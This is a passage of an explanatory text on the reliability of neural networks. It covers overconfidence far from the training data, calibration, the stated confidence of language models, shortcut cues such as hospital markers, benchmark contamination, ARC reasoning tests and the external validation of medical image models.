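Some inputs differ from the training data much more than an X-ray from another hospital does. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network can give answers with almost 100% confidence on such inputs. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score follows a straight-line formula. Moving away from the training data in a fixed direction eventually leads into a region that goes on forever. From then on, the gap between the top two raw scores grows in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns a wide gap into near-certainty. With two possible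 answers, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% confidence.

The theorem covers almost every direction, but it does not directly apply to pictures because it needs inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. The researchers therefore also tested pictures experimentally. A network trained on CIFAR-10's ten categories had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, for which all ten possible answers were wrong. Its average confidence on images of random noise was 82.5%.

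Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, studied milder changes, distorting test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration error on CIFAR-10 pictures, in percentage points. The ensemble averages the probabilities from ten separately trained networks.

| Method | Median over all distortions | Upper quartile |
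|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less when the distortion was severe. On ad-click data, it slightly increased the median calibration error compared with the unadjusted network. Ensembles did best on most of the tasks, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Averaging would not fix the two-hospital model, though, because every well-trained copy would rely on the marker.

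Hekler and colleagues found that the newer networks they tested stayed much better calibrated on distorted pictures, partly because extra confidence offset their initial underconfidence. Recalibrating them first removed that underconfidence. For one network, a recalibration method called temperature scaling added 3.4 points of calibration error on the most distorted pictures. On four sets of medical images, the type of network mattered more than whether it was newer or older. Convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, the other main design, so results from web photographs are a poor guide to which medical model to trust.

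A network can also be confident when most of the picture is missing. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept only the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture that contributed most to the network's confidence and blanked out the rest. A 20-layer network classified about 92.5% of both the full and the reduced pictures correctly, and its confidence was on average 3.5 points higher on the reduced ones. Four people who tried to classify similar reduced pictures averaged 19.2% accuracy.

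New networks trained only on the remnants also scored about 92.5% on remnants of the test pictures. The researchers concluded that the pixels carry real statistical patterns, which would improve a network's score on a held-out test. However, they used the original network's answer to choose which pixels to keep, so the selection itself may have contained some information about that answer. A second copy of an 18-layer network correctly classified only 25.8% of the first copy's remnants. The experiment is stronger evidence that a network can be confident without a recognisable object than it is about what networks use in a complete picture.

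### Three kinds of confidence in language models

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, using a softmax to assign a probability to every option in its vocabulary. These internal probabilities are one signal of its confidence. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which it produces as more text, and the tone of an answer can be anything from hesitant to completely certain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated internal probabilities and poorly calibrated percentages, or the reverse. Users mostly rely on the percentages and the tone, and many companies do not reveal the internal probabilities.

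The internal probability covers the wording of an answer as well as its truth. If a model might write either "pneumonia" or "lung infection", its probability is split between two versions of one answer, and researchers have to decide how to combine them. Such choices may help explain why studies disagree about which signal is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which signal ranks higher can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same.

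The confidence percentages that small models state contain little information about whether their answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of their internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers the stated percentage to match. This lowered the calibration error in every model tested, which suggests that the network contains useful information that doesn't reach the text.

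Some larger models are better at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

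The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, so a score above 0.1875 doesn't prove miscalibration. There is more direct evidence that Flash-Lite was miscalibrated, because it was severely overconfident on questions about physical scenes and the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident on questions nobody could answer without having been there. Averaging over all the questions would partly hide these errors.

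*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people who express it are right. The best *ConfidenceBench* results count against the strongest version of this claim, but 200 questions and one volunteer are a small basis for a general conclusion. The test also did not examine the move from familiar to unfamiliar data, which a hospital would worry about. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) did. When the researchers sampled several answers and averaged the confidence the model stated each time it gave the most common one, the calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar data and 30.5 on unfamiliar data. Extra training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2, so the error on unfamiliar data was still slightly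 higher than the original model's error on familiar data.

There is less evidence from medicine. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a test in which models answer clinical multiple-choice questions that have information missing or no correct option. When no option is correct, substantial confidence in any answer is misplaced. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes calibration research on models that answer questions about medical images as still at an early stage.

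Confidence expressed through tone is harder to test than a stated percentage, because someone has to decide what percentage "probably" stands for before calculating a calibration error. Refusals are also ambiguous, since most refusals to the *ConfidenceBench* questions about book wording concerned copyright rather than doubt.

### What the repairs assume

Recalibration works if the labelled cases used to fit it resemble the cases the model will be used on, as Guo and colleagues assumed. A temperature fitted at hospitals A and B would not help the new hospital, because the model is already calibrated at A and B. Refitting the temperature on local patients would not be enough either. With two possible answers, temperature scaling can lower the model's confidence in "pneumonia" towards 50% but never below it, and the true figures are 25% and 4%.

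A different correction is exact if the sign is as informative at the new hospital as it was at A. Before any sign is considered, the odds of pneumonia are 4 to 1 at A and 1 to 9 at the new hospital, a 36-fold drop. Dividing the model's odds by 36 turns 12 to 1 into 1 to 3, which is 25%, and 4 to 3 into 1 to 27, which is about 4%. To make this correction, the new hospital needs reliable diagnoses for a sample of its own patients.

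Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to a person. A common method, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes, flags any input whose confidence score falls below a threshold. This works only if unfamiliar inputs get lower scores. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers. After they trained the network to have low confidence on noise, the share of house numbers accepted fell to 12%. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training pictures, the share stayed at about 71%. The new hospital differs from A in how many patients are ill, but its X-rays look just like A's, so no detector that uses only the image would flag them.

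Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers that should include the right one a chosen share of the time, say 90%. A developer takes 99 diagnosed cases not used in training and ranks them by the probability the model gave the correct diagnosis, from highest to lowest. The probability in 90th place becomes the cut-off. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose probability is at least that high. If she comes from the same source as the 99, she is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set has at least a 90% chance of including her correct diagnosis. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger.

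The guarantee that the sets include the right answer is an average over all patients, and it depends on the data coming from the same source. With many cases from hospitals A and B, the cut-off for the two-hospital model is 43%. Patients at A with the sign get a set containing only "pneumonia", patients at B without it get only "healthy", and everyone else gets both. These sets include the right answer for 95% of all patients but only 75% of the healthy patients at A. At the new hospital, they include the right answer for only 77.5% of patients, and 75% of the patients whose set contains only "pneumonia" don't have it.

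A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, though according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a language model trained to continue text does not do this by default. Declining helps only if the remaining answers are accurate enough to act on. With a 90% threshold at the new hospital, the two-hospital model would decline to answer for the 700 patients without the sign, nearly all of them healthy. It would answer for the 300 with the sign and be wrong about three-quarters of them. Ovadia and colleagues saw a similar failure with real genetic data. They trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with DNA from 60 other classes mixed in. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

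## Experiments that plant false cues or alter the test

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a false cue can change only that cue and see whether the answer changes. In the two-hospital example, she could take an X-ray from Hospital B with no marker and no sign of disease, and paste the marker into the corner. The lungs are unchanged, but the model's estimate of the chance of pneumonia rises from 8% to 57%, so its answer changes from "healthy" to "pneumonia". If she edits the true sign out of an X-ray from Hospital A, the estimate falls from 92% to 57% and the answer is still "pneumonia". Editing an image might itself affect the estimate, so she should also paste in a meaningless patch and check that the estimate stays the same.

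Psychologists used this method long before neural networks existed. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's post about her lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the test conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. He had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop tapping.

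In Mitchell's other example, psychologists reported in 2007 that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When they made it bounce in both kinds of scene, the infants showed no preference. The first group disputed this, but a 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference either.

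She draws six principles for testing AI from this kind of research. Researchers should design control experiments that could reveal another way of getting the right answer, and vary test items in ways that should not matter. They should also guard against seeing human qualities in machines, investigate how a model reaches its answers, separate its underlying ability from its performance on one test, and study its failures, including results that disappoint them.

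### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, planted a false cue in photographs by placing waterbirds and landbirds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set had water behind them, and most landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

The researchers trained a standard image network to tell the two kinds of bird apart and measured its accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background. The network averaged 97.3% on new pictures, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four figures, was 60.0%, not far above the 50% it would get by guessing.

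Average accuracy can hide a failure like this. A group the size of the 56 waterbirds on land makes up about 1.2% of the pictures, so a network could misclassify the whole group and lower the average by only about 1.2 points.

The researchers saw the same pattern with two cues that nobody had planted. A network that recognised blond hair in the celebrity photographs, with gender as the false cue, averaged 94.8% accuracy but 41.1% in its worst group. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another averaged 82.5%, with 65.7% in its worst group. Its false cue was words such as "never" and "nobody", which appeared unusually often in the collection's contradictory sentences.

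### Rebuilding an old test

Even a test without a false cue can become unreliable if people use it too often. Many teams adjust their models to do well on the same public test pictures and publish the versions that score best, so some of the top scores may just be luck. If a hundred people guess the answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions, the best will probably get more than 60 right, but that person will do no better than anyone else on the next hundred. By 2019, researchers had been competing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost a decade, so this was a serious worry.

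In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could account for only about one point of the ImageNet drop, because the new test set had 10,000 pictures.

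That left two main explanations. Either the models had overfitted to the old test through years of repeated use, or the new pictures differed from the old ones in some way. The researchers separated these by comparing many models, and found that the ImageNet scores closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The better model's lead grows from 10 points to about 11. If later models had improved by fitting the old test pictures, their lead should have shrunk. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. A method that predated neural networks' success on ImageNet lost 11.0 points, about the same as the best network, so years of competition probably did not cause the drop.

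Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. So small decisions about which pictures to keep changed the scores by about as much as five years of progress in the field.

This is good news about one kind of overfitting, but it is weak evidence about dataset bias. The new pictures came from the same websites as the old ones, so a shortcut such as background blur could work on both tests.

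### Fresh questions for language models

A language model's training data may include the test itself. In February 2026, OpenAI reported from an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, that models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that solves such a problem may be recalling the answer. Mitchell adds that a model can sometimes piece together an answer from similar questions, even if it hasn't seen the exact one.

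This makes scores on medical licensing exams hard to interpret. Mitchell warns that tests for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for a machine with a very different capacity for memorising. A tester could check for memorisation by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the patient's name or the order of the options, and then one that should, such as whether the patient is pregnant. A model that has only memorised the question might change its answer when the options are reordered but keep it when the patient is changed to be pregnant.

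Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied this idea to puzzles on which GPT-3 had roughly matched or beaten people, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They wrote new puzzles of this kind using made-up alphabets, some with the letters in a different order and others with symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report a similar check on a more recent model in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Testers usually give language models the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, so the researchers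 replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "?".

When punctuation replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On a harder successor, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary and suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. It may also find grids of punctuation harder to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. Either way, the usual score overstates how well the model can find the puzzles' rules when the notation changes.

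A model can't answer newly written puzzles from memory, but its results on them are harder to compare with results on the old ones. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles based on ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". Eight models averaged 54.4% on the public puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones. The gap may be partly due to models having seen the public puzzles. Some of the new puzzles may also be harder. Those about counting, for instance, show the count as stripes over the original grid instead of as separate bars.

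### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC also lets researchers examine the reasons a model gives for its answers, though in 2023 the gap between people and models was already obvious from the answers alone. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) found that GPT-4 was still far behind people, and that GPT-4V, its version for images, did worse than the text-only version.

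Two years later, Beger and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model got 75.6% of the grids right when it worked with text and could run code, compared with 73% for people. They also asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state the rule behind each answer. They then sorted the rules by hand according to whether they matched the puzzle designer's intention, fit the examples in an unintended way, or failed to fit them.

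In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that appeared least often, sort them as numbers and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right grid, but it depended on which digit happened to stand for which colour.

When o3 got the grid right, its rule was the intended one 72.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Gemini, 80.3% for Claude and 91.1% for people. The researchers left nearly a fifth of people's rules for correct answers out of the human figure because they couldn't classify them. If those rules all counted as failures, the human figure would be 74.0%, about the same as o3's and below Claude's. People also saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used a shortcut that relied on the digits.

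The classification is reasonably reliable. Four people who independently classified 192 of the rules agreed 84.8% of the time on average. But the stated rules may not show how the models worked. The rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model could write a matching rule without having used it. When a model attempted the same puzzle three times, its three rules fell into the same category only a little over half the time.

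The test score could also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often seemed to identify the rule but make a mistake in producing the grid, and all three models had trouble determining the correct grid size.

Mitchell lists this study and one that tests newer models among her papers for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The second paper, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tests whether a model that can solve an ARC puzzle can also use the puzzle's rule in other ways. Each model had to write a program that applied the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, make up a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which each model succeeded. The researchers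 made the 50 new puzzles themselves.

| Model | Right grid, public puzzles | All five uses, public puzzles | All five uses, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 1 |

These drops look large partly because passing all five uses is harder than passing one. GPT-5.4 passed each use between 74% and 85% of the time. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five on only 34% of the public puzzles, compared with the 46.6% it achieved.

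The researchers tried to separate this effect from a real gap in understanding by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every use. The model failed at least once 25.5% of the time when tested once on each of the five uses, and 20.2% of the time when tested five times on a single use. Much of what the test detects is therefore ordinary unreliability, and the variety of uses contributes less.

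This unreliability still matters to someone who depends on the answers, because a model that explains a rule correctly once may not apply the same rule the next time. In 639 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that passed all the original examples for a puzzle, but in 113 of them it failed to make up a valid pair of its own. It did each task in a separate conversation, so it may have worked out a different rule the second time.

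The results on the new puzzles are harder to interpret because the models also got fewer of the basic grids right, between 17% and 64%, and the researchers think these puzzles are harder than the original ones. They kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, but did not measure how well people do on the five uses. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money.

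### Whether larger models solve the problem

Some evidence suggests that better models rely less on quirks of a particular test. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the best model lost 2.9 points, while a much weaker one fell 12.5 points from its original 85.6%. Mondorf and colleagues also found that larger models did better within each family they tested. For example, Qwen3.5 scored 63.5% with 27 billion parameters and 32.9% with 9 billion. But Qwen3, an older model with 32 billion parameters, scored only 10.5%, so size was not the only factor.

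Each of their puzzles had ten test grids, which made it possible to tell whether a model had found a rule or had only been right once. The larger Qwen3.5 model solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. That 23% is still far more than the roughly 1% expected if the model had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid regardless of the puzzle. It seems to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and only a partial one for many others.

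The number of examples made a large difference. When the researchers trained a small network with 18 million parameters on three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it did so in 58.3%, a higher share than any of the large models reached with three. Many rules fit three examples, and more examples eliminate some of those rules.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for signs of more general ideas inside the large models. They compared the internal numbers representing each puzzle with those for two others, one that used the same kind of action, such as recolouring, and one that used a different kind. In a middle layer of the Qwen3.5 model, the puzzle with the same action was closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 71.6% of the time when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that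 such models learn more than surface patterns, though the researchers have not shown that the model uses this structure when it answers.

A model's internal representations can also preserve information that nobody wants it to use. PathoROB is a robustness test for models that read images of tissue. When it was applied to 20 pathology models with images from 34 medical centres, several grouped the images more by centre than by biology. This doesn't prove that their diagnoses are wrong, but a diagnostic model trained on these representations could easily learn to use the centre as a shortcut if one centre had most of the cancers in the training data.

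### Training for the worst group

To stop a network from neglecting small groups, such as waterbirds on land, Sagawa and colleagues trained it to minimize the average loss in the group where that loss was highest. Low loss in the other groups then can't offset high loss in that one.

In the two-hospital example, the marker rule is wrong for every healthy patient at A and every sick patient at B, so its worst-group error is 100%. The rule based on the true sign is wrong for 25% of sick patients and 25% of healthy patients at each hospital. Worst-group training therefore leads to the true-sign rule, even though ordinary training leads to the marker rule.

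Memorisation can make this method fail in a large network, as it can with the extra weight on rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that they had to prevent it, either by penalising large network weights thousands of times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. The table shows the percentage of new cases that models got right after ordinary training, run until the network had fitted its training data, and after worst-group training that stopped early.

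| Task | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Relation between sentences | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Average accuracy fell by one to about four points, while worst-group accuracy rose by 12 to 47. Neither part of the method was enough alone. Stopping early under ordinary training reduced worst-group accuracy for birds to 6.7%, and worst-group training without the extra restraint made no difference for hair colour.

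Networks trained for the worst group can still overfit small groups. In one such bird network, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. The researchers therefore proposed adding an allowance to each group's loss during training, in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of examples in the group. A group of 56 gets ten times the allowance of a group of 5,600, so training puts more weight on reducing its loss. This can compensate for some of the uncertainty in a small group, but it doesn't make the 56 pictures more varied.

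### Retraining the last layer

Another repair takes less computation because it keeps most of the network unchanged. The earlier layers of an image network turn a picture into a set of features, and the last layer sets how much each feature counts towards the answer. If the network has learned the true feature as well as the false cue, a developer can retrain only the last layer, using a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicts the answer.

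In the two-hospital model, the marker multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4 when present and divides them by 4 when absent. The true sign multiplies or divides the odds by 3 in the same way. If the developer assembles a new set in which half the patients with the marker are sick and half of those without it are sick, the marker no longer helps predict pneumonia. Retraining on this set reduces the marker's factor to 1 and leaves the sign's factor at 3. The model's accuracy becomes 75% in all four groups.

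This can't work if the earlier layers never learned to detect the true sign. That may have happened with Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits and vehicles, where the networks relied entirely on the digits. The developer would then have to retrain the earlier layers too, or start again with better data.

Both repairs require someone to suspect the right cue. Worst-group training, as Sagawa and colleagues used it, requires a group label for every training example, though not for the new cases the model will judge. Retraining the last layer requires examples that break the link between the cue and the answer. A hospital can easily record which scanner took each X-ray, but nobody would have thought to sort the animal photographs by background blur until Mitchell's student looked at what his network was responding to.

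### Planted and natural cues

Experimenters who plant a false cue know exactly where it is and how often it appears with each answer, so they can show that the cue caused an error and check whether a repair worked. Such experiments can't show how often models outside the laboratory rely on similar cues, because the experimenters chose how strong to make the planted ones.

Planting a false cue can also exaggerate the problem. A duck pasted onto a forest floor may have odd edges or lighting, and a network could fail because the picture looks strange rather than because it contains trees. One control would be to paste ducks onto new water scenes in the same way and see whether accuracy falls there too. The hair-colour task used unedited photographs, and its worst group did even worse, which suggests that artificial pictures are not the whole explanation. The two tasks are too different to show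 which kind of cue is more harmful in general.

Natural cues are often harder to change one at a time. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. Its X-rays may differ from the others in sharpness, in the patient's posture and in the tubes and wires on the chest, all of which are associated with serious illness. A developer can erase a printed label, but she can't turn a bedside X-ray into a standing one without also changing how the lungs look. Some of these differences may also be useful medical evidence, so removing all of them could make the diagnosis worse.

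## Checks of medical models on new hospitals and patient groups

External validation tests a model on data from outside the sources used to train it. Unlike an experiment with a planted cue, it does not require anyone to guess what the model relies on. If a shortcut works only at the hospitals that supplied the training images, the model's score should fall at a new hospital. Researchers have used this check on medical image models since at least 2018. It has exposed serious faults, but it misses some shortcuts because they work in every hospital.

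### The area under the curve

Most of these studies report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of sick patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging goes from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

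The two-hospital model has an AUC of 0.88 on X-rays from A and B together, where the marker alone would score 0.80. Within either hospital, every X-ray has the same marker status, so the marker can't help rank patients, and the model's AUC is 0.75, the same as the true sign achieves by itself. The pooled AUC is higher because many of its pairs match a sick patient from A with a healthy one from B, a comparison that no doctor at either hospital has to make.

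The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they are all too high. The model's AUC would still be 0.75 at the new hospital where its confidence was wrong by 58 percentage points on average.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in real X-rays. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two. The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both.

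The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two sources combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 overstated how well it could tell sick from healthy patients within one hospital, since its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The lower Indiana score therefore doesn't show that the network got worse at a new hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images and NIH supplied 80% of the rest, so a rule that used only the hospital's name reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images.

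The difference was larger in practice than in AUC. For each test, the researchers set the threshold so that the network would catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test, but only 23% in Indiana.

The researchers trained another network to see whether it could recognise the hospital. It correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the token would probably not have hidden the source. When they divided the network's final map of each picture into 49 areas, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. This overstates how widely the traces were spread, because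 each area also carries information from the pixels around it, but differences in scanners and image compression could affect a whole picture.

A model built for a single hospital could have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers learned this only after looking through the images by hand.

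They also tested directly whether the hospitals' different pneumonia rates had inflated the score. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
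| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks scored higher on the ordinary test when the hospital an image came from was a better predictor of pneumonia. In Indiana they scored lower than the balanced network, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and the confidence intervals overlap. The balanced network scored 0.732 there (95% CI 0.645 to 0.819), and one of the others scored 0.641 (95% CI 0.552 to 0.730). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the ordinary test score was inflated, but weaker evidence that the networks became worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

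The labels also differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, so a network trained there was learning a slightly different task. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may come from this difference in labeling rather than from shortcuts.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In a more extreme case from early COVID-19 research, several teams took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and all their other X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined the result using a similar dataset, which they built from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 NIH X-rays.

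Networks trained on these images did well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers measured AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, though the trade publication CLP Magazine reported the drop as accuracy falling by half. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset. This surprised the researchers because the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, though from different collections and years.

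The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks tested only on COVID-19 images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop was therefore not due to patients whose lungs looked normal.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images and the edges of the picture. To test whether the markers affected the network's predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the X-ray without the disease, and divided them by about 280 for the X-ray with it. When the researchers instead swapped random patches of the same size, at most four in 1,000 swaps had as large an effect.

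Such a test is needed because a network can respond to a cue that does not affect its diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) report a possible example in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. One attention head, a component that determines which parts of an image a network draws on, concentrated on text in the corner of 62% of 200 chest X-rays. The head did this in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, so it had not learned the behaviour from hospital data. Disabling it in a network trained for diagnosis changed only 5% of the answers, and changes were no more common for the X-rays on which it had picked out the text. The researchers argue that other components carry the same information, but the text may instead have had little influence on the diagnoses.

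The COVID-19 study also found shortcuts that an outside test could miss. In both datasets, patients' positions in the image differed similarly between the sick and the healthy, and networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex. A model that used these cues would keep part of its score at a new hospital without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

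Later researchers looked for such cues in the data before anyone trained a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of cue. Sharpness and contrast separated the COVID-19 images from the others in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Each network can detect only the kind of cue it was built for.

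The faulty COVID-19 models may have done little direct harm. DeGrave told CLP Magazine that doctors probably used them rarely, if ever, because they usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

### Ink around a mole

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network approved for medical use in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without violet ink beside them. They then cropped the inked photographs to show little more than the mole.

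| Photograph | Melanomas found, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 harmless moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
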